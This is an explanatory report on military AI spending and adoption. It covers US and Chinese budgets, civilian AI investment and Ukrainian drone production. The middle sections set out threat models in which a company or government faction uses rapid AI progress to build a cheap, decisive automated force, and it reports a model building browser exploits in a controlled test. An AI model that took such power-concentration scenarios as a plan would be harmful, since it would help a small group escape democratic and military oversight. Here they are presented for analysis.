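Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He credited the figure to Bloomberg journalists who had searched the budget a couple of years earlier, and noted that the Pentagon had no good figure of its own. He concluded that the Pentagon's top priority was really the F-35 fighter, not AI, whatever its leaders said.

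The estimate predates the 2027 request, which sought $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that link commanders, sensors and weapons. Of this, $46 billion was a one-time sum for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", computing infrastructure that the government would own. The table shows how the total changes as the definition widens. Each row includes the one above it, and the shares are of the department's full request of $1,450 billion.

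| What the count includes | 2027 request | Share of request |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | $2.2 billion | 0.2% |
| Applied AI and command networks | $12.5 billion | 0.9% |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $112.5 billion | 7.8% |
| Counter-drone systems | $133.1 billion | 9.2% |

If the one-time infrastructure is excluded, Scharre's figure of 1 per cent still holds, and so does the comparison with the F-35. The Senate committee's bill provides $14 billion for the F-35, more than the $12.5 billion requested for AI and command networks.

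Drones make the largest difference to the count of AI spending. The Pentagon's category includes remotely operated vehicles, so a drone counts at its full price even if a person flies it and it carries no AI. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, but most are only as effective as their pilots, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Counting drones at full price therefore overstates how much the Pentagon spends on AI.

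Software is harder to find in a budget. An AI program that helps a fighter jet identify targets may appear only as part of an upgrade to the aircraft. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes a search of budget documents for words such as "autonomous". Such a search misses any programme that officials described in other terms.

Cloud spending is similarly hard to classify because the same servers can run AI models, payroll and email. In 2022 the Pentagon signed a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and an analyst has to decide how much of the bill to count as AI. The table may also count some items twice, such as AI software for a drone, and it leaves out AI in classified programmes that the published totals don't identify.

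### How much civilian firms invest

Even the broadest of these counts is small next to what the technology companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Their latest plans for 2026, as reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), come to as much as $740 billion:

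- Amazon: about $220 billion
- Alphabet, Google's parent company: up to $205 billion
- Microsoft: about $170 billion
- Meta: up to $145 billion

The four companies' planned investment is about four-fifths of what the US government spent on defence in fiscal 2026, and about 60 times the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and command networks, excluding one-time infrastructure. The $46 billion for that infrastructure, which the Pentagon meant to spend over several years, equals about three weeks of the companies' planned investment.

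These comparisons show only orders of magnitude. The companies' spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and some of it is outside the United States.

More importantly, to use a data centre in a war, a military also needs secure networks, its own data, sensors to find targets and weapons to strike them. Defence budgets still pay for most of those, while most of the data centre's computers serve civilian customers.

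But a small part of this computing capacity would be large by military standards. If US forces used 1 per cent of what $740 billion buys, they would be using $7.4 billion worth of equipment, more than the $6.8 billion the Pentagon requested for 2027 to build AI into its weapons, systems and office work. The forces would pay for the time they used, so some of the cost would appear in the defence budget, but they would not need the $7.4 billion up front.

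The Pentagon also tries to direct private investment towards military needs. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $20 billion for its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to firms in industries that matter for defence. The office has authority to lend up to $200 billion. The US budget records a loan at its expected cost to the government, not its full value, so lending can be several times the budgeted sum.

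The same document proposes a $1 billion fund that could invest in AI hardware. After 2027, returns and asset sales would finance the fund, so its later investments would need no new money from Congress. Both programmes cover much more than AI, and the request for both depends on the stalled reconciliation bill.

### Contracts with the AI laboratories

US forces buy access to most of their advanced AI models from the companies that develop them. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.2 per cent of what the four technology companies invested that year.

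The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helps American officers find and choose targets. It originally relied on computer vision, which recognises objects in images. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted by Steckler, said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, a civilian language model made by Anthropic, raised the number to 5,000.

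Anthropic had developed Claude mainly for civilian customers, so the Pentagon got this improvement without paying for most of the development. The figures come from one official, and they measure how fast staff can process targets, which is only one step in an attack. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. This is far below 5,000 a day, so other parts of the operation must have limited the number of strikes.

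The companies can also set conditions on military use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted fewer restrictions, responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label that can keep a firm out of defence work. *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that a model too restricted to use in combat is a liability to the military.

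That argument takes the Pentagon's side, but the dispute shows a weakness in counting civilian AI as military potential. A government can use a weapon it owns as it likes, but if it depends on a company's model, it may lose access during a disagreement. The proposed AI Arsenal would reduce this dependence by giving the government its own computers, although the government would still need models to run on them. The Arsenal would also move more of the cost of military AI into the defence budget. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the procurement line for this infrastructure had no funding in 2025 or 2026.

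### Government access before release

The US government can also see some models before the public does. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

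Early access gives officials time to test what a model can do, including how well it could attack computer networks, at almost no cost to the defence budget. But the Pentagon still needs a contract or some legal means of compelling the company before it can use the model in military operations.

### Military-civil fusion in China

China has a policy for moving technology between its civilian economy and its armed forces, known as military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. It encourages private firms and universities to work for the military, and the military to share its technology and facilities with them.

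Kania and Laskai (2021) argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that China's military-civil fusion policy was still more an aspiration than an achievement, and that China was partly trying to copy the close ties between the US military, universities and companies. American officials have sometimes said the policy gives the Chinese military access to anything a private company develops, which Kania and Laskai considered an exaggeration.

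Chinese military contracts provide more direct evidence. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 AI equipment contracts from 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, many of them founded after 2010. They estimated that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. This was just under 1 per cent of the official defence budget, a share close to Scharre's figure for the United States.

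A later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms manufacturers and research institutes were still among the leading suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms outside the traditional defence industry that reported no state ownership.

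This is good evidence that the Chinese military can buy AI from private firms, and that Kania and Laskai's description may now be out of date. It is weaker evidence about how much the policy has added to China's military capability. The notices leave out secret contracts, and the number of contracts a firm has won is a poor guide to their value or to whether the equipment worked. The firms might also have sold to the military without any such policy, as American companies do.

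## The case that military AI could accumulate quickly on a small budget

Civilian firms already pay for most of the chips and models that armed forces would need, so a state could build up military AI without a large increase in its defence budget. Some researchers go further and expect AI to raise capability per dollar much faster than guided weapons or stealth did. They think a technological lead could make up for a very small budget. States that spend a small share of GDP on defence would also have room to spend far more in an emergency.

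### Software that costs little to copy

An air force has to train every pilot separately, often at a cost of millions of dollars. Once the air force has a program that can fly an aircraft, it can copy the program to thousands of aircraft and pay only for the chips that run it. One update can then improve all of them, whereas mechanics would have to fit a better engine to each aircraft.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

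*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that falling chip prices make it possible to put capable AI into every drone. A drone that finds its own target depends less on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone costs $1,000 and one in five hits its target, so each hit costs $5,000. If a $50 chip raises the success rate to three in five, each hit costs $1,750, even though each drone now costs $1,050.

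Attacks on computer networks can be even cheaper because they need no physical weapon. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (reported in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The model found the flaws by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, so cheaper attacks do not necessarily give the attacker an advantage.

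Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They estimate that a model released in early 2025 could score 75 per cent on a hard science exam for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

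The best models, however, keep getting more expensive to create. Separate Epoch research, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, suggests that their training cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A state can buy last year's capability for very little, but, as with fighter aircraft, that may not be enough against a rival with this year's.

### What the growth in computing capacity measures

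Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for AI computing, and they are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity of all those chips to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Computing power per dollar spent on chips | 1.5-fold | Since 2023 |

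The first rate comes from Juniewicz and You (2026), *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It was higher in 2023, at about sixfold, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release.

The capacity to run agents grew faster than raw computing power because it also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) bases its estimate on an index of how many requests a chip could serve at once. A Russian account of the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a likely range of 4.2- to 5.1-fold growth and cautions that the index measures what the hardware could do in theory. In a check with one large model, a leading chip achieved only about half the calculated rate. Epoch expects growth to slow. One recent change of chip generation raised capacity per chip eightfold,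 but the next should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

These rates cover chips worldwide, most of which serve civilian customers. They do not measure military capability or how much an extra chip would help an army.

Growth in the computing power of chips sold reflects both cheaper computing and higher spending. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch's finding that computing power per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year. If the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on them must grow about 1.7-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.49). An armed force that bought its own chips would therefore have to increase its spending on them by about 70 per cent a year to keep up. With a fixed budget, the computing power it bought each year would grow by only about 49 per cent, although better software would add to what each chip could do.

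### A century of progress in a decade

AI could also speed up the invention of weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves very rapidly, partly because AI systems do the research that improves them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of human research effort at about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, grows at least 25-fold a year. Lower running costs for a given level of performance account for a factor of ten, and more computing power for the remaining 2.5. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate. This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the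 world's research. But once AI does as much as all human researchers, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

Newer data roughly support the estimate. If spending on chips grows 1.7-fold a year and the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a fixed share of that spending buys about 22 times as much AI work each year as it did the year before. This check is rough because companies can also cut prices by accepting losses.

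Discoveries increase more slowly than research effort, because the easiest ones come first and more researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise 600-fold, or nearly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their cautious scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

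The century's worth of progress is an average across all technology, which weakens the argument when it is applied to weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research would speed up most where scientists can rely on reasoning and simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. The progress might therefore include large advances in mathematics and software but smaller ones in rocket engines or explosives. Software for hacking or for controlling drones could improve very quickly while the drones themselves improved slowly.

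The argument also depends on when AI matches human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought likely within two decades and possible well within one. AI already helps with AI research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month, though this doesn't measure how much more they discover.

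MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster invention to lead to an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories and more robots without being limited by the supply of human workers. Industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months. If an economy doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years. Even if the share spent on defence fell to a tenth of its original level, the armed forces would have about a hundred times as much to spend.

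They expect such growth to change who can build an army. A company with the best technology might be able to create an automated force from scratch. They estimate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar.

### Davidson's calculation

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, combines rapid progress with slow military purchasing in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. The calculation has three steps:

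1. Technological progress becomes 30 times as fast as in recent history, so one year brings 30 years' worth of progress.
2. The armed forces take three years to buy new technology. By then their equipment is 90 years out of date at the old pace, which Davidson rounds to 100. A delay of one year would leave it 30 years out of date.
3. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defence. A force with technology 30 to 100 years more advanced might defeat it with a hundredth of the money, or $10 billion.

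Davidson is mainly worried about groups with no legal authority to build an army, such as a private company or a faction in government that bypasses normal procurement. The official armed forces would be too slow to take the same opportunity. Davidson therefore suggests making military procurement much faster, probably by automating it, and monitoring for secret weapons production. Another option is to delay rapid technological progress until procurement is fast and safe. Davidson acknowledges that speeding up procurement goes against the instinct of many people in AI safety, who would rather delay the military use of AI.

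The assumed speed of progress is 30 times that of recent history, so a three-year delay would leave the armed forces 90 years behind. If progress were ten times as fast as in recent history, or a century's worth in a decade, the same delay would leave them 30 years behind.

The challenger would also need time to design, test and build its weapons, so its lead depends on the difference between the two delays:

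lead in years of ordinary progress = speed-up × (military's delay − challenger's delay)

A 30-fold speed-up would give the challenger a lead of 60 years if it took one year and the armed forces took three, but no lead if both took three. The armed forces might also buy faster once they recognised the danger. Ferguson reports that Ukrainian drone makers, who work directly with combat units, now release new versions within weeks.

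### How many dollars a technological lead is worth

The third step is the most uncertain, because Davidson does not explain why a lead of 30 to 100 years would be worth a hundredfold difference in spending. We can test it by assuming that capability per dollar improves at a steady rate for each year of ordinary progress:

advantage in capability per dollar = (1 + yearly improvement)^(years of lead)

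A hundredfold advantage requires an improvement of about 5.3 per cent a year if the lead is 90 years, or 16.6 per cent a year if it is 30 years. The table shows the annual budget that would buy as much capability as the US budget of $1 trillion.

| Yearly improvement | 30-year lead | 60-year lead | 90-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $740 billion | $550 billion | $410 billion |
| 3% | $410 billion | $170 billion | $70 billion |
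| 5% | $230 billion | $54 billion | $12 billion |
| 10% | $57 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.2 billion |

There is no single historical rate of improvement to use. The official price indices for missiles imply an improvement of less than 1 per cent a year. Bombing improved faster. One aircraft in 1991 could do the work of 108 bombers in the Second World War. A B-17 bomber cost about $240,000 in 1944, or roughly $1.9 million at 1991 prices, so 108 of them cost about $200 million. An F-117 stealth aircraft cost about $43 million to build. The cost of the aircraft needed for the same work therefore fell by a factor of about five in 47 years, or a little over 3 per cent a year. This excludes the crews, whose numbers fell much further, and the cost of developing the F-117.

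At 3 per cent a year and with a 90-year lead, the challenger would need about $70 billion. That is seven times Davidson's figure but only 7 per cent of the US defence budget. With a 30-year lead it would need about $410 billion, which would be hard to spend unnoticed.

A single invention can raise military capability more than decades of gradual improvement. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the United States spent on the Second World War. No army of the 1930s, however large its budget, could have withstood a modern nuclear arsenal. If AI research produced a weapon of that kind, Davidson's $10 billion might be more than enough.

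However, the table compares yearly budgets, and the challenger would face a force that the United States had built up over decades. If a third of a $1 trillion budget went on equipment, and equipment lost 10 per cent of its value each year, the accumulated stock would be worth about $3.3 trillion, or 330 times the challenger's $10 billion. The United States would also have nuclear weapons, although it could hardly use them against a group operating on its own territory.

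The $10 billion would not pay for the AI itself either. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of one data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the hardware for the leading AI supercomputer will cost $200 billion by 2030 if current trends continue. A large AI company would already have the computers, so its additional costs could be much smaller, but a faction in government would need access to someone else's computers.

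Ferguson agrees that cheap AI weapons are making expensive crewed ones obsolete, but disagrees that this favours small powers. Ferguson expects that being a superpower in this kind of warfare will require investments comparable to those the United States and the Soviet Union made in nuclear weapons.

### Aschenbrenner's historical cases

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies a similar argument to rivalry between states in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, could give a state a decisive military advantage. In his scenario, billions of automated scientists could develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade, while robot factories produced millions of interceptors and billions of drones.

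Aschenbrenner thinks this advantage could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and missile defences might stop any missiles the enemy still launched. The attacker would have to find and disable nearly every weapon, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. No state has yet shown it can do this to a large nuclear power.

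The main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Aschenbrenner credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Biddle's research suggests that Iraqi mistakes explain part of this result. A larger problem for the small-budget argument is that the coalition was also much richer. The United States alone was spending about $300 billion a year on defence, many times as much as Iraq, so the war is weak evidence on whether technology can make up for a smaller budget.

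Aschenbrenner's second example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel, the United States and their partners stopped 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. But an Israeli estimate put the cost of that night's defence at more than $1 billion. Such defences can also be depleted quickly, as the 2026 war with Iran showed.

Aschenbrenner also compares superintelligence with the arrival of the atomic bomb. Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, yet the Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The American arsenal was small at first, and using it would have meant another world war. The nuclear monopoly therefore did not bring the complete dominance that Aschenbrenner predicts for superintelligence.

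If a century of progress took a decade, a state would need to be two to three years ahead to have a lead like the one Aschenbrenner describes in the Gulf War. Current leads are shorter. In cyber capabilities, the best downloadable model is only six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. At the faster pace, a lead of that length would be worth five or six years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

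A state could also gain an advantage by running more copies of the same model. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. With equally good software, American users could run about seven times as much AI as Chinese users, although most of those computers serve civilian customers.

### Room to mobilise

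A state with a low defence share can increase its spending many times over if it considers the danger great enough. US defence spending peaked at about 37 per cent of GDP in the Second World War, compared with 2.8 per cent in 2026:

37 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 13

With a GDP of about $31.6 trillion, the United States would spend about $11.7 trillion a year at the wartime share. If capability per dollar also doubled, the country could buy about 26 times as much capability each year as it does now.

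The United States took about three years to convert its economy to war production. Defence spending was under 2 per cent of GDP in fiscal 1940, over 5 per cent in 1941, over 17 per cent in 1942 and over 35 per cent in 1943. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941 and completed its first bombers there in the autumn of 1942, but did not reach a rate of about one an hour until 1944.

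Today's economy could not easily repeat this. In 1940 about one American worker in seven was unemployed, and output grew by about three-quarters over the next four years, so much of the extra military production came from growth. An economy with few idle workers would have to take more from consumption and civilian investment. The typical build-up identified by the IMF, which adds 2.7 percentage points of GDP in nearly three years, is a more realistic guide to what a government might do short of a world war. A build-up of that size would almost double US defence spending as a share of GDP, adding about $850 billion a year.

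Rivals could mobilise too. China spends 1.7 per cent of GDP on defence and could increase its spending about 22-fold before reaching 37 per cent. Full mobilisation by both China and the United States would narrow the relative American lead in spending. If both spent the same share of GDP, China would spend almost two-thirds as much as the United States at market exchange rates, up from 35 per cent now.

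Data centres could switch to military work faster than car factories did, because they can run military software on the same chips. At the end of 2025, five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. A US government with the necessary legal powers could therefore take over a large amount of this computing power by giving orders to a few firms. Weapons would take longer because factories would still have to make them.

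Sean Lavelle, a US Navy officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the United States should build up drone production now, even though the software is imperfect, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. Cheap drones are also easier to mass-produce than bombers were. According to Ferguson, Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026, while a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 by 2027.

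## The case that adoption and production will set a slower pace

An AI model adds little to an army until soldiers have it, trust it and have enough machines to run it on. Adoption is the buying, testing, training and reorganisation that a force needs before it can use an available technology. Many specialists in military technology expect adoption and factory output to limit military AI more than the quality of the AI does. If they are right, laboratory progress will reach armed forces slowly, whatever their budgets.

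### Eight barriers in the US military

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, studied these limits for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, using autonomous drones as the test case. The evidence comes from Steckler's service and interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, defence companies and universities. Steckler sorts the limits into eight groups and judges how each would change in a total war against an equal opponent.

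| Barrier | Example | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Gives way after early resistance |
| Bureaucracy | Different offices managed the Switchblade drone and its munition | Speeds up quickly |
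| Politics | Congress has kept the Air Force from retiring an old drone for over a decade | Among the first to fall |
| Industry | Drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing parts stay missing |
| Testing | The Fire Scout drone helicopter needed six years of tests after its first flight | Faster, with a minimum standard |
| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI update during fighting with the Houthis | Stays difficult |
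| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Somewhat faster, but commanders keep control |

Several of these barriers held back Replicator, the Biden-era drone programme. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Two officials from the programme blamed bureaucracy. Replicator spent the armed services' existing funds, so the services made it use their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft.

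The Army also continued a failing project for years. From 2014 it paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took too long to launch and could not fly in winds that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. But officers had little reason to report failure, and the project lasted until 2025.

Some programmes move quickly. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later.

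These cases show that the barriers are real, but not how many years of delay each one adds. Steckler also chose a hard case, autonomous drones. Software that only analyses information should spread faster, because it needs no airframe and is cheaper to test.

### What a war would not fix

A state that spends a small share of its GDP on defence can spend far more in an emergency, but it cannot buy parts that neither it nor a friendly country makes. Steckler expects shortages of rare earths, batteries and simple chips to continue after a war starts. American labour would also remain expensive, with factory workers still earning about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones.

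Armed forces need time to learn to use new equipment well, even when it has already been built. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024 and took several more months to have much effect. Rushing equipment into service can also cause losses. In the Second World War the US Army rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

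### Competition over adoption

Paul Scharre argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and China compete more over adopting AI than over spending. The interview included an estimate that AI makes up 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre put the gap between the two countries' leading AI laboratories at six to twelve months, but thought the US military was at least five years behind the laboratories, and perhaps ten. On that view, a laboratory lead of a few months would give little advantage on the battlefield. He said that in most tactical revolutions, such as the arrival of the tank, finding the best way to use a technology mattered more than having it first.

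The argument can be put as a sum:

lead in fielded AI = laboratories' lead + rival's adoption delay − own adoption delay

Suppose American laboratories are one year ahead, but US forces take five years to adopt a new model and Chinese forces take three. Chinese forces would then be one year ahead in the AI they use. If both forces took five years, US forces would keep the one-year lead. A laboratory lead can therefore survive a long adoption delay, but a small difference between the two countries' delays can cancel it.

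Scharre doubts that either side has a clear advantage in adoption. Chinese forces may accept less reliable systems because they feel behind. But the Chinese officers Scharre has spoken to are also sceptical of AI and want people to supervise it.

Scharre's estimate of five to ten years is informal, and some uses have come sooner. US forces used Claude in their strikes on Iran the year after the Pentagon announced its contract with Anthropic. However, the model was added to the Maven targeting system, which had been in development since 2017, and counting from that year gives a time closer to Scharre's estimate.

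### Electricity as a precedent

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who served in the Pentagon under President Biden, describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He thinks it is a mistake to look for an AI equivalent of the stealth bomber or the nuclear weapon. A general-purpose technology adds to military power through many separate uses and by making the economy richer. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the US government adopts them slowly, and that China might get the same technology later but use it sooner.

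In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) examined how long electricity took to change warfare. They define a general-purpose technology as one that can keep improving, has many uses and depends on other inventions and changes. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, saved little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could reorganise the work. In the United States those gains arrived in the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions.

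Armed forces were slow adopters too. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Radar, which relies on the same discovery, became important only in the 1940s. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

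Submarines spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference to the type of technology, since a submarine is one weapon with a few uses.

They also argue that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to benefit fully from electricity. If AI follows this pattern, the United States and China should gain much more than states that only import it.

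Electricity is only one case, and the length of the delay depends on which invention it is measured from. AI may also spread faster, because much of it runs on existing computers and networks, while electricity needed new power stations and wiring. Some benefits of electricity also came early. British radio intelligence, for example, was already important against German submarines in the First World War. The history supports the claim that the largest effects come after the first ones more strongly than it supports a 40-year delay for AI.

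### A worked example of a bottleneck

In the war with Iran, US staff could process targets much faster than their forces struck them. A simple model shows how one scarce input can hold back the whole force. Let capability be the harmonic mean of software quality and the number of airframes, meaning the drones or aircraft that run the software:

capability = 2 ÷ (1/software quality + 1/airframes)

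Both inputs start at 1, so capability also starts at 1. If software becomes ten times better and the force acquires 20 per cent more airframes, capability rises to 2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/1.2), or about 2.1. With only 20 per cent more airframes, even perfect software could not raise capability above 2.4.

| Software quality | 1.2 times the airframes | 5 times the airframes | 10 times the airframes |
|---|---|---|---|
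| 2 times better | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 times better | 2.1 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 100 times better | 2.4 | 9.5 | 18 |
| No limit | 2.4 | 10 | 20 |

The ceiling comes from the choice of formula. The harmonic mean is a special case of Adams's formula for soldiers and equipment, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1.2, close to Adams's estimate for soldiers and equipment, tenfold better software and 20 per cent more airframes would give 3.8 times the capability, and there would be no ceiling. Much of the disagreement about the pace of military AI is therefore about how far better software can make up for fewer machines.

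Attack drones come close to the pessimistic case. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the proportion of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, or about fivefold. But the proportion cannot exceed 100 per cent, so perfect navigation would raise it by only another third. After that, hitting more targets requires more drones, because each one explodes when it strikes. Attacks on computer networks have no such limit, and Scharre expects AI to have its fastest effects there.

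### How fast Ukraine built its drone force

Ukraine is the best test so far of how fast a country can adopt and produce such weapons. Most of its drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small aircraft that a pilot steers through goggles showing live video.

The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's 2022 output at about 5,000 drones. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026).

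| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 | not given |
| 2023 | 800,000 | 160-fold |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 2.8-fold |
| 2025 | about 4 million | 1.8-fold |
| 2026 | 5–10 million (estimates and plans) | 1.3- to 2.5-fold |

Sources disagree about how many drones Ukraine will produce in 2026. Most independent estimates are five or six million (Kyiv Post, 2026). In April the defence ministry was aiming for more than seven million (Wall, 2026), and by July President Zelensky was claiming a rate of 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

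Growth on this scale counts against the view that production must be slow, but part of it came from replacing imports. The Public's *Ukraine has reached a new stage in drone production* reports that nearly all the drones Ukraine used in 2022 were made in China. Ukrainian firms could start by assembling parts that Chinese factories already produced in huge numbers, and most of the drones were simple.

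A lack of money also limited output. Ukrainian manufacturers used only 37 per cent of their capacity in 2024, according to Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine’s Drone Economy*, because the government could not afford to buy everything they could make. Output still falls short of what the army wants. Euromaidan Press cites an estimate that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month but needs about 2,500.

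### Cheap drones and their share of losses

An FPV drone costs between $300 and $400, according to Just Security. Prices vary more for larger models. Vector's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, or very roughly $230 to $800, for a drone with 10-inch propellers.

Four million drones at $400 each would cost $1.6 billion, about 2 per cent of Ukraine's military spending in 2025. Yet drones cause most of Russia's losses. Ukraine counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, and drones accounted for 32,739 of them, or 71 per cent, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

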